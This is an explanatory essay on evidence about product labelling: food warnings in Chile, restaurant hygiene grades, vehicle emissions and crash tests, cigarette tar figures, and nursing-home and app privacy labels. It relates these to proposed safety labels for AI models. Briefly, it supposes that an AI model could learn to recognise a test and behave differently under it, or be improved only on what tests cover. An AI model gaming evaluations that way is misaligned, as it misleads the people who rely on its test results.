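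The trial covered more than 20,000 callers. On some calls, the computer prompted the sales agent to read a short script about energy savings. On others, the agent was supposed to mention a rebate of $25 or $100 on an ENERGY STAR model. On some calls, the agent would earn a $25 bonus for selling an ENERGY STAR model, twice the hourly wage and ten times the usual sales incentive. Some calls were assigned a combination of these treatments.

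The information alone had no measurable effect, but agents often didn't pass it on. They reported reading the script on nearly half of the calls where they were supposed to, but a research assistant who listened to 2,122 recordings found that the true figure was 15% to 20%. Allcott and Sweeney therefore estimated the effect on callers who heard the script, and ruled out an increase of more than about 1.5 percentage points in the share buying an ENERGY STAR heater.

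The bonus alone didn't work either, but the $100 rebate raised the share of callers who bought an ENERGY STAR model. That share was 0.9% in the control group, and the rebate increased it by between 0.6 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on how the analysis allowed for agents' silence. The $100 rebate and the bonus together increased it by between 4 and 22 percentage points. Few callers received that combination, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the result suggests that agents promote a product when they expect both a reward and a willing buyer.

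Allcott and Sweeney argue that the agents were strategic rather than lazy. Agents tended to save the script for callers who seemed interested in efficiency, and learned from experience that most callers weren't interested at the normal price.

In a follow-up survey, 52% of the buyers who responded believed they had bought an ENERGY STAR heater, but only 2.1% had. Only 17% of the people contacted completed the survey, so the exact figures may not hold for all customers. Still, the gap is so large that asking buyers whether they had bought a certified heater would have been an almost useless measure of actual purchases.

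People often get AI through an intermediary too. A school may buy a tutoring app without choosing the model inside it, and a consultant may recommend whichever model is easiest to install. A label on the model would have to influence the app maker or the consultant, who may have other priorities. Pupils and parents might also assume that the app uses a certified model, as many water-heater buyers assumed that their heater had the seal.

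### When more information changes nothing

Researchers have also tested whether ignorance explains which cars people buy. In *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, Allcott and Knittel (2019) ran two experiments that gave fuel-economy information to people shopping for a new vehicle. The information had no effect on the average fuel economy of the cars they bought. The Ford-MIT Alliance funded the work, as Allcott and Knittel disclosed in their 2017 working paper, and the finding helps carmakers who oppose strict standards. Random assignment limits how much a funder's interests could affect the comparison, but it does not stop those interests from affecting which information the researchers chose to test.

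An average effect of zero can have more than one cause. Buyers may already know enough, or they may care more about price, size and comfort. Some may also have overestimated the savings from an efficient car while others underestimated them. Correct information would then push the two groups in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

In the water-heater survey, the average customer overestimated how much money an ENERGY STAR model would save, so an accurate figure could have made the seal less attractive. The effect of a safety label will similarly depend on what buyers believed before they saw it. A mediocre grade could change people's minds if most of them think a model is safer than it is, or reassure them if they expect worse. Chile's food law allows researchers to study how prior beliefs shape a label's effect.

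Allcott and Knittel also estimate that American fuel-economy standards are much stricter than necessary to correct the kinds of misinformation and inattention that their experiments addressed. Strict standards may still be justified, because pollution harms people who didn't choose the car. An unsafe AI model can also harm people who didn't choose to use it.

### Choices that people only state

Researchers have also studied security labels for internet-connected devices, such as cameras and thermostats, using stated-choice surveys, which ask people to choose between imaginary products that differ in a few listed ways. If half of respondents choose a $60 camera with a security label and half choose an otherwise identical $50 camera without one, the typical respondent appears to value the label at about $10. Researchers vary the price and features across many questions to estimate how much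 weight people give to each.

This method is useful when few labelled products are on sale, as is now true of AI. But respondents see the label in a short list of facts and are asked to consider them all. The survey therefore measures how people compare products after noticing the label, not whether they would notice it, and more than half of the French shoppers did not. Respondents also don't pay the extra $10, and some will want to seem careful.

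There is no fixed ratio for converting stated choices into sales. The factor of 17 comes from one comparison of food labels, in which even the laboratory participants spent real money. Someone forecasting demand for a safer AI model would do better to run a small trial on a site where people choose and pay for models.

### Habits and producers

Most label trials are too short to show whether people form lasting habits. The randomized studies of calorie labels ranged from a single visit to 13 weeks. After that, shoppers could lose interest or gradually learn to use the label. The English modelling study assumes that the initial effect continues, for lack of evidence either way.

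Trials also hold the products fixed. The French researchers measured how shoppers chose among existing quiches and pastries, not whether manufacturers changed their recipes, and a ten-week trial with temporary stickers gave manufacturers little time or reason to change them. Yet the 14% rise in sales of the healthiest products could matter more to a manufacturer than to the average shopper's diet. A company that sells 100,000 quiches at a profit of €1 each would earn an extra €14,000 if a top grade raised its sales by the same percentage. Whether that would justify improving the recipe depends on what the change costs and whether rivals improve theirs too.

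## What happened to buyers and producers after labelling laws

A permanent law gives manufacturers more reason to change a recipe than a short trial does. Chile's black octagon law took effect in June 2016. Packaged food with added sugar, salt or saturated fat must carry one octagon for each limit it exceeds. The first limits for solid food were 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams, and stricter ones followed in 2018 and 2019. The law also banned selling labelled food in schools and advertising it to children under 14, so the octagons may not explain every change after 2016.

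### Breakfast cereal in Chile

*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) examines purchases by 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer, from May 2015 to March 2018. It focuses on 94 breakfast cereals, about 60% of which received at least one octagonal warning label, and compares nutrition tables from before and after the law.

To learn what shoppers believe when there are no labels, researchers asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such law at the time, to estimate the sugar and calories in each cereal. The correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.76 for sugar but only 0.26 for calories, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

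After the law, sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones, and the gap lasted until the end of the data. Barahona and colleagues divided the labelled cereals by what the Argentine respondents believed about their calories. Sales of cereals people already thought were high in calories dipped, then recovered after about six months. Sales of cereals people had wrongly thought were lower in calories fell by about 40% and stayed down. This suggests that a warning works mainly by correcting a mistaken belief.

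These figures compare labelled cereals with unlabelled ones, which gained some of the customers the labelled ones lost. If two cereals each sell 100 boxes and 25 buyers switch from the labelled one to the unlabelled one, sales become 75 and 125. The labelled cereal then sells 40% less than the unlabelled one, though its own sales fell by only 25%.

Another possible explanation for the difference between the two groups is that people who buy cereals with a healthy image care more about health, and so react more strongly to any warning. But evidence from other foods also suggests that beliefs matter. Araya, Elberg and colleagues (2022) compared Chilean shops with and without labelled packages, which reached different shops at different times. They found that labels reduced demand for cereals but not for chocolates or cookies, which few people mistake for health food.

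An AI label should likewise have most effect when a model that buyers trust gets a bad result.

Producers responded too. By 2018, 13 of the 55 cereals that had exceeded the calorie limit no longer did, and eight of those were right at it. Nine of the 27 cereals that had exceeded the sugar limit were also below it, six of them with between 20 and 22.5 grams per 100 grams. Economic theory predicts this bunching at a pass mark. Average sugar content fell by 11.5%, from 21.5 to 19.1 grams, and average calorie content by 2.8%.

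Many producers replaced sugar with sweeteners such as maltitol, stevia and sucralose. Managers at the two largest cereal companies told the researchers that they wanted the new version to be indistinguishable from the old one, and that they used blind tests to check. Barahona and colleagues estimate that avoiding an octagon raised production costs by about 4.4% of the average cereal price. They assume the substitutes are harmless. If some aren't, the health benefit is smaller than the fall in sugar suggests.

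### How producers' responses change the best limit

Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market to separate the effects of buyers and producers. Shoppers in the model care about price, taste and harm to their health. They revise their beliefs about a cereal based on whether the box has an octagon. Producers choose the prices and recipes that earn them the most. The table shows the estimated benefit to shoppers, converted into dollars.

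| What can change after labelling | Gain per shopper per year |
|---|---|
| Buyers' choices | $0.27 |
| Buyers' choices and prices | $0.25 |
| Buyers' choices, prices and recipes | $0.46 |

Price changes slightly reduced the gain, because producers charged more for unlabelled cereals once demand for them rose. Reformulation more than made up for this, and the final gain was 70% larger than the gain from buyers' choices alone. It was only 1.8% of what shoppers spent on cereal, and 8% of what they would have gained from knowing the exact contents of every box. Producers' profits hardly changed on average, but some companies lost more than 20% of theirs, and those whose cereals seemed healthier than they were lost the most.

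Reformulation also raised the average sugar content of unlabelled cereals, because sugary cereals that dropped to just below the limit joined that group. Interviews suggested that shoppers in Chile didn't realize producers might be doing this. In the model, the extra sugar in unlabelled cereals cancels out the benefit of lower-sugar recipes, and the health gain comes from fewer calories.

Producers' responses also affect where a government should set the limit. Barahona and colleagues examined this in a simpler version of the model, in which shoppers are mistaken only about sugar. If recipes never change, a label can only sort existing cereals into two groups, so the best limit is the one that makes the sorting most informative, which is 16.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams. A limit that almost all or almost no cereals exceed would be of little use to shoppers.

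If producers can change their recipes, the best limit falls to 8.5 grams. A cereal with 12 grams of sugar has no octagon under a limit of 16.5 grams, so its producer has no reason to change it. Under a limit of 8.5 grams, the producer can avoid an octagon by removing 3.5 grams of sugar.

A lower limit also has a drawback, because some producers will give up on meeting it. The producer of a cereal with 20 grams of sugar must remove 3.5 grams to meet a limit of 16.5, but 11.5 grams to meet a limit of 8.5. In the model, the added production cost rises with the square of the reduction, so the larger cut costs about 11 times as much. The stricter limit still does better overall, with shoppers gaining 20% more and sugar intake falling by an additional 38%. Chile's final limit for solid food, 10 grams, is close to the limit that does best in the model, although legislators based the limits on the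 contents of unprocessed food.

Someone who sets a limit for AI models based only on how it divides today's models may therefore make it too lenient. How much stricter it should be depends on how quickly costs rise as models are made safer, and nobody has an estimate of that comparable to the one for cereal.

Barahona and colleagues also compare labels with a sugar tax. Labels work better when shoppers have mistaken beliefs, while a tax works better when shoppers lack self-control or their choices impose costs on other people. This limits what an AI label can do about harm to third parties, because even a fully informed buyer may not care about it.

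### Other Chilean foods

Cereal was an unusually favourable case. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) extended the research to all food sold at Walmart in Chile. Sugar per dollar spent fell by 9%, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams, and calories per dollar fell by 6%. Changes in recipes and in what people bought both contributed.

Shoppers mostly switched between similar products. Cereal's share of breakfast spending was 9.9% both before and after the law, so people didn't give up cereal for eggs or fruit. Categories in which nearly every product had an octagon, or nearly none did, accounted for 59% of spending, and octagons were little help in choosing between products in those categories.

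Labels had less effect where people already knew what they were buying. For soft drinks, the correlation between people's beliefs about sugar content and the actual content was 0.94, and sales of labelled drinks fell by only about 10% relative to unlabelled ones. Labels had no clear effect on sales of candy or burgers.

Reformulation varied even more. Producers cut sugar to below the limit in nearly all the yogurts that had exceeded it, but in only about 5% of the cookies. Sweeteners can cheaply replace sugar in yogurt, but cookies need sugar for bulk and may crumble without it. By 2021, after the limits had become stricter, most drinks had moved to just below the new sugar limit. The change in solid foods was smaller and came largely from yogurt.

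AI companies may also fix whatever is easiest to fix. A company might find it easy to train a model to add a warning to medical advice, but much harder to make the model resist every attempt to misuse it. A single label covering both could quickly improve the warnings while doing very little for resistance to misuse.

Because the law applied to the whole country, Barahona and colleagues had no unaffected shops or products to compare these results with. The law is a likely cause, since the fall in sugar closely matched its timing and products clustered just below its limits, but the exact size of its effect is less certain.

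### Sugar in Chilean drinks

*Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change* (Sehgal, Ng and colleagues, 2026) used a different data set of purchases of about 3,500 drinks by more than 2,800 urban households. Before the law, households bought 17.1 grams of sugar in drinks per person per day. This fell to 13.2 grams under the first limits and 11.2 grams in the first year of the second limits, a total fall of 35%.

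Sehgal and colleagues calculated how much sugar purchases would have fallen if only recipes had changed, if only the amount people bought had changed, and if only their choice of drinks had changed. In the first two years, recipe changes accounted for 1.1 grams of the 3.9-gram fall, and people buying less accounted for 1.2 grams. In the third year, recipe changes accounted for only 0.3 grams of the 2.0-gram fall, while switching drinks accounted for 1.1 grams and buying less for 0.8. The third-year figures add up to slightly more than the total because the method estimates each effect separately.

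Over the whole period, buyers' choices accounted for 47% of the fall, and producers' changes, including introducing and withdrawing drinks, accounted for 26%. The rest came from combined changes that the method can't assign to either side. Most drinks that stayed on the market kept their old recipes, so a fairly small number of popular drinks must have produced much of the benefit from reformulation.

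The pattern over time is plausible, because a producer that can cheaply remove sugar will do so soon after the law takes effect and then has less left to remove. Few acted much earlier. Sehgal and colleagues cite evidence that, before the law began, producers reformulated fewer than 2% of products in large Santiago supermarkets specifically to avoid the octagonal warning labels.

The study found that sugar purchases fell by 35% after Chile's labelling law, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how much they would have fallen anyway. Chileans may already have been losing their taste for sugary drinks, and the school and advertising rules may also have reduced demand. Dividing the fall between buyers and producers doesn't solve this problem, because a household may buy less cola for reasons unrelated to the warning label.

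The Walmart research gives a reason for caution. If shoppers already knew which soft drinks were sugary, they should have learned little from the octagons, yet Sehgal and colleagues attribute the largest share of the fall to people buying less. Both results can be correct. The Walmart comparison would not detect a decline that affected labelled and unlabelled drinks equally, and the household data include juices and milk drinks, which people may have known less about. A decline across both labelled and unlabelled drinks could also have had causes other than labels.

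### Producers in other countries

Producers outside Chile have also changed their recipes in response to labels. A 2019 review by Shangguan and colleagues found that labelling reduced the artificial trans fat in products by 64% and the sodium by 9%, but the trans fat average comes from only three studies and the sodium average from four. The review found no clear change in calories, saturated fat or fibre, though few studies had measured them.

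Trans fat was a favourable target for labelling because manufacturers could use other oils instead. Publicity about heart disease and bans in some places also gave them reasons to remove it, so the 64% figure is a poor guide to the effect of a label alone.

Whether producers reformulate seems to depend on the form of the label. A 2023 review of front-of-package labels found that producers reformulated after governments introduced interpretive labels, but not after the introduction of non-interpretive ones. Sehgal and colleagues cite reformulation after warning labels in Peru and Mexico, and a fall of about 13% in the sugar content of Ecuador's soft drinks after the country introduced traffic-light labels. Producers can reformulate to avoid a red light or an octagon, but a list of amounts has no obvious point at which a product looks bad.

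This comparison gives some reason to expect that AI companies would respond more to a grade or a warning than to a table of test scores. It is weaker evidence than an experiment, because governments that require warnings may also tax sugar or restrict advertising, and their labels are more often compulsory.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

Los Angeles County once seemed to provide the best evidence that a label could improve people's health. In November 1997, a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants post their hygiene inspection grades in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

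*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Scores also rose in cities where restaurants could choose whether to display their cards, which fits the theory that good businesses will volunteer their results. But Jin and Leslie cautioned that these restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory.

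Jin and Leslie found that the hygiene grade cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles by 20%. They looked at admissions to check whether hygiene had improved, because inspectors might have become more generous once a grade affected a restaurant's income.

Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after this result was published. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of the debates the paper identified. Ho and colleagues initially accepted the result, but began to question it while planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades near Seattle, when they found that hospital admissions varied too much to reliably detect even a 20% fall.

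Jin and Leslie's hospital data started in 1995. Ho and colleagues collected earlier data and found that Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. The outbreak peaked around 1994 and appeared to come mainly from a single large egg ranch. Illness then fell across the region, including in Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

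| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California, as if its counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found about the same "effect" as in Los Angeles.

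They also found a flaw in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison and assumed that these followed the same trend as foodborne illnesses outside Los Angeles. But admissions for foodborne illness were falling there, while admissions for other digestive illnesses were rising. By averaging the two trends, the model underestimated how much foodborne illness had fallen elsewhere and so exaggerated the improvement in Los Angeles.

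With this corrected, and with the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory grades is zero. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so the estimate doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that admissions in Los Angeles still fell markedly compared with central and Northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading may have spread to neighbouring counties.

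In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) replied that it was implausible for grading in Los Angeles to have reduced illness across Southern California so quickly. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about 120 miles from Los Angeles. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. Any benefit should therefore have appeared first in Los Angeles and only gradually elsewhere, but the supposed effect appeared throughout the region in the first quarter of 1998. Egg producers' new safety measures are a simpler explanation for the drop in illness.

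Handan-Nader and Ho also extended the data back by two years, to 1993, and found that Los Angeles and Northern California had followed different trends well before grading began. This makes Northern California a poor comparison. By then, the two sides agreed on part of the statistical problem. Handan-Nader and Ho quote Jin and Leslie as accepting that the corrected model's results were "more trustworthy".

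The critics have the stronger case, and the 20% hospital figure should no longer count as evidence that grades prevent illness. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so those still stand. But without the hospital figure, it is unclear how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from inspectors scoring more generously.

Anyone who judges an AI label by counting incidents could make a similar mistake. If a few large hacking incidents make up most of the count in the year before a labelling law, the next year will probably look better whether or not the label works. Comparing the change with the trend in places without the law would help, but only if the same incidents had affected those places.

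### Water suppliers whose customers couldn't leave

A 1996 change to American law required water suppliers to send customers an annual report that included any violations of drinking-water standards. Most households can't switch water suppliers, so the reports provide a test of whether disclosure can work without the threat of losing customers to a rival, which restaurants and cereal makers face.

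Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers had to mail a water quality report directly to customers, while smaller ones could use less direct methods. They estimate that the mailing requirement reduced total violations at the larger suppliers by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

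Suppliers may have feared complaints, political pressure or embarrassment. Writing the report may also have drawn managers' attention to problems they had neglected. The data can't easily separate these explanations, and large suppliers may have been improving faster for other reasons, such as bigger budgets. Suppliers also collect their own water samples, so some of the fall in recorded violations could come from changes in testing rather than in the water.

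Many people who use AI are in a similar position to these customers. An employee, for example, may have to use the model their employer chose. The Massachusetts results suggest that a bad safety report could still lead a company to improve its model if the people who receive the report can put pressure on the company without switching models.

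## What tests of labelled products show about gaming

Researchers in Los Angeles and Massachusetts could not fully tell whether products had improved or only their records had. The surest way to find out is to measure the labelled product again, outside the official test. People have done this for cars, cigarettes, nursing homes and phone apps, and have found producers improving their scores in ways that range from fraud to neglecting whatever the test leaves out.

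### Tuning a car to its test

Every new car in the European Union has an official figure for fuel use, which also determines its official carbon dioxide emissions. For many years the figure came from the New European Driving Cycle, a laboratory test in which a driver runs the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, checked these figures against fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, most of them in company cars. At each fill-up, a payment card recorded the litres bought and the driver typed in the odometer reading.

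Reynaert and Sallee define the gap as the extra fuel a car uses on the road, as a percentage of the official figure. A car with an official figure of 4 litres per 100 kilometres that uses 6 on the road has a gap of 50%. The average gap was about 12% for models released in 1998 and almost 55% for those released in 2014. Official fuel use fell from 6.2 litres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014. On the road, it fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. They estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement after the EU began to regulate emissions was false.

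The timing suggests that fines and taxes based on the test led to much more gaming than the label alone. The same test had supplied the figures on consumer labels for about a decade before 2007, and the gap had stayed fairly small. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average emissions of the cars each company sold. If carmakers had changed nothing, the fines would have averaged €1,250 per car. Several countries also began to tax cars according to their official emissions. The gap then grew at every carmaker in the data.

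Drivers could have changed over the same years, for example by choosing different models or driving further. When Reynaert and Sallee allowed for the model, fuel type, season and distance driven, the gap still grew by about 41 percentage points. Allowing for the age of the car reduced the growth to 34 points.

Carmakers could improve their test results in many ways without breaking the rules. According to press and industry accounts that Reynaert and Sallee cite, carmakers taped over seams in the bodywork, removed wing mirrors and roof racks, and overinflated tyres. They could also tune an engine to the exact speeds used in the test. Carmakers paid the outside laboratories that ran the tests.

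The EU began to phase in a more realistic test in September 2017. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report from the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), uses fuel records that German drivers posted on a website to trace the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions over two decades. The gap grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016. An older ICCT estimate, in Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, was 42%, so the peak is uncertain. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30% under the old test and 8% under the new one.

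Before the change, ICCT researchers expected the new test to roughly halve the gap. One of them also warned that it had new loopholes that could let the gap grow again, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). The gap did grow again, reaching 12% in 2023, though it seems to have levelled off in 2024.

People who post their fuel use online may not be typical drivers, but since 2021 new cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records their fuel use. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from 7.8 million cars and found a gap of 18% for conventional cars and ordinary hybrids registered in 2021, and 19% for those registered in 2023. These figures are higher than the German ones, probably because they include more company cars, so comparing the 8% from 2018 directly with the 19% from 2023 would exaggerate how fast the gap has grown.

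Some of the remaining gap would exist even if nobody gamed the test, because cold weather, traffic and air conditioning all use extra fuel. Even a slowly growing gap can cancel out the progress shown on a label. The average official emissions of new cars, excluding zero-emission cars, fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by 1%.

### Recognising the test

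Volkswagen went much further by fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The software worked because the official test was predictable. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the government's violation notice, which lists the clues the software used, including the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel. The steering wheel was a useful clue because in a laboratory a car's wheels can turn at motorway speed while nobody steers.

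The affected cars were nearly half a million Volkswagen diesels sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2015, according to a Congressional Research Service report (Yacobucci, 2015). DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators began to investigate after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, measured high emissions from Volkswagen diesels in 2014. The researchers had put portable instruments in the cars and driven them on ordinary roads, which revealed emissions that repeating the laboratory test would have missed, however often or carefully it was done.

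The EPA then told carmakers it would add checks to find such software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015).

The line between tuning and cheating is harder to draw. In July 2026, the High Court in London rejected most of the claims that five other carmakers had used illegal "defeat devices". The judge decided that the term covers only devices meant to sense the test and make emissions controls work differently in response, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The carmakers argued that emissions controls may legitimately work differently in some conditions. The claimants' lawyers said that courts elsewhere in Europe interpret the law much more broadly. In October, the High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal, according to Claims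 Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026).

A rule that depends on a device's purpose requires someone to prove that purpose, but a limit on emissions in ordinary driving does not. This difference matters for AI because a model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it to.

### Improving only what the test covers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it added a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

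IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes repeating the institute's driver-side crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all with good ratings for the driver.

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
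| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than into the driver's. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, concluded that such intrusion was the main reason for the different ratings. Engineers who removed the bumper covers could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on each side. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides but protected the driver better, so only a crash test could reveal the difference.

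The results don't show that redesigns made passengers less safe, because the institute didn't compare old and new versions of each car. It had also encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that meant they could improve more models quickly. Many cars on the road carry only a driver. Still, a buyer who saw a good rating had no way of knowing that it covered only the driver's seat.

Carmakers seem to protect both sides of a car when both sides are tested. In an older IIHS test, 40% of the car's width hits the barrier on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run a similar test on the other side, and many models are sold worldwide, so they may face both. When IIHS ran its test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, both did well. This is a small sample, but one of the two cars was the worst performer in the newer test.

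The institute introduced a passenger-side rating in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award in 2018, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). By 2023, virtually every car it tested earned a good rating on both sides. Carmakers had shifted effort away from the unrated passenger side, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, and rating that side largely corrected the problem.

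But the test still left out the back seat. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) describes an update to the older test that adds a second dummy behind the driver. All 15 small SUVs in the first round had been rated good in the original version, but with the second dummy, two were rated good and nine poor. Among people wearing seat belts in cars from 2007 onwards, the risk of a fatal injury was 46% higher in the back than in the front. The back used to be safer, but that changed largely because carmakers gave the front seats better airbags and seat belts.

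### When the test is unlike ordinary use

In 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission began measuring the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke with a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filters of "light" cigarettes. The holes let in air that diluted the smoke, so the machine recorded less tar. Smokers could make up for the dilution by taking larger and more frequent puffs, and many covered the holes with their lips or fingers.

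In a study published in 2000, Mirjana Djordjevic and two colleagues recorded how 133 people smoked and then set a machine to copy them. Smokers of low-yield brands took puffs of about 49 millilitres every 21 seconds and received 2.6 times as much tar as the official figure. For medium-yield brands, the ratio was 1.9. Suppose the official figures for two brands are 8 and 14 milligrams. The first figure is 43% lower, but at these ratios smokers would get about 21 milligrams from the lighter brand and 27 from the other, a difference of only 22%.

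Even that may overstate the benefit. In 2004, Jeffrey Harris and colleagues reported on about 940,000 Americans followed for six years. Lung cancer deaths were about as common among smokers of very low-tar and low-tar cigarettes as among smokers of medium-tar filter cigarettes.

The Commission withdrew its support for the method in 2008, after 41 years, and US law banned words such as "light" and "mild" from cigarette packets in 2010. Manufacturers then used colours to distinguish the same brands, so smokers could still infer the banned claims from the packet. Marlboro Lights, for example, became Marlboro Gold.

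A more recent example is the plug-in hybrid, a car that can run on either a battery or an engine. Regulators calculate its official emissions by assuming that drivers will cover a certain share of the distance on battery power, with a higher share for cars that have a longer electric range. Suppose a car emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on its engine and none on its battery. If regulators assume that it will use the battery for 85% of the distance, its official figure is 22.5 grams per kilometre. If the real share is 25%, it averages 112.5 grams, five times as much.

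Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 also emitted, on average, five times their official figure on the road, up from about 3.7 times for those registered in 2021. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calculates that the 2023 cars emitted 5% more on the road than the 2021 cars, although their average electric range was 25% longer. The longer range had improved the official figure without making the cars cleaner in use. In 2025, the EU began to correct its assumption about how much of their driving these cars do on battery power, and it has scheduled another correction for 2027 or 2028.

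The error in this test comes from the regulator's assumption, so the carmaker does not need to interfere with the test. But the assumption still gives carmakers a reason to sell a larger battery that owners may rarely charge. An equivalent test for AI models would use short, polite conversations when real users have long ones and give the model access to their files.

### Scores that producers report themselves

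In some schemes, producers supply the data behind their own labels. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. State inspectors provide part of the rating. For years, the homes reported their own staffing, and they still report many facts about residents' health.

In 2018 the government began to take nursing homes' staffing levels from payroll records. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News compared the new figures with the old ones and found that seven in ten homes had fewer staff than they had reported. The average fall was 12%. The old figures covered only the two weeks before an inspection, and a home could bring in extra staff when it expected inspectors, so even truthful reports could overstate staffing for the rest of the year.

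Underreporting of falls was an even larger problem. Prachi Sanghavi and two colleagues used hospital bills to find 150,828 falls that seriously injured nursing-home residents between 2011 and 2015. They reported in 2020 that homes had recorded only 57.5% of these falls in the data used for public ratings. In 2025, the inspector general of the US health department found that homes were still leaving out 43% of such falls, about the same share as before. By then the government had replaced homes' own staffing figures with payroll data, but homes continued to report falls themselves.

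Both checks used records kept for another purpose. A home that leaves workers off its payroll can't easily pay them, and a hospital has a financial reason to send a bill. An AI label could similarly use insurance claims or customers' incident reports, which would be harder for a producer to adjust than its own test results.

Apple's privacy labels for apps have had little checking. Since December 2020, developers have had to state what data their apps collect, and Apple publishes the answers in its App Store. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues examined 1,759 apps in 2022. Of the apps labelled as collecting no data, about 80% contained software from a tracking company, and about 69% contacted a known tracking domain the first time someone opened them. Such contact doesn't always break Apple's rules, but it is hard to reconcile with the label.

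Google introduced similar labels in 2022. In 2023, the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. Each company had written both documents, so the comparison tested whether they were consistent and did not measure what the apps did.

Developers may get these labels wrong without meaning to. In another 2022 study, Tianshi Li and colleagues watched 12 developers fill in Apple's form. The developers sometimes omitted data they were required to report and sometimes reported data they didn't have to. Many developers also add other companies' software to their apps without knowing everything it collects. A company that builds on someone else's AI model would have the same difficulty. Stricter penalties would do little to prevent honest mistakes, but a clear form and automatic checks could help. So far there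 is no good evidence that the error rate has fallen much.

### Stopping at the limit

A label can be accurate and still lead producers to do the minimum. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, studied American refrigerators and the ENERGY STAR seal. Each refrigerator has a legal maximum for electricity use, which depends on features such as its size and whether it has an ice maker. Before 2004, a refrigerator model had to use at least 10% less electricity than its legal maximum to earn the seal. The required minimum saving rose to 15% in January 2004 and 20% in April 2008.

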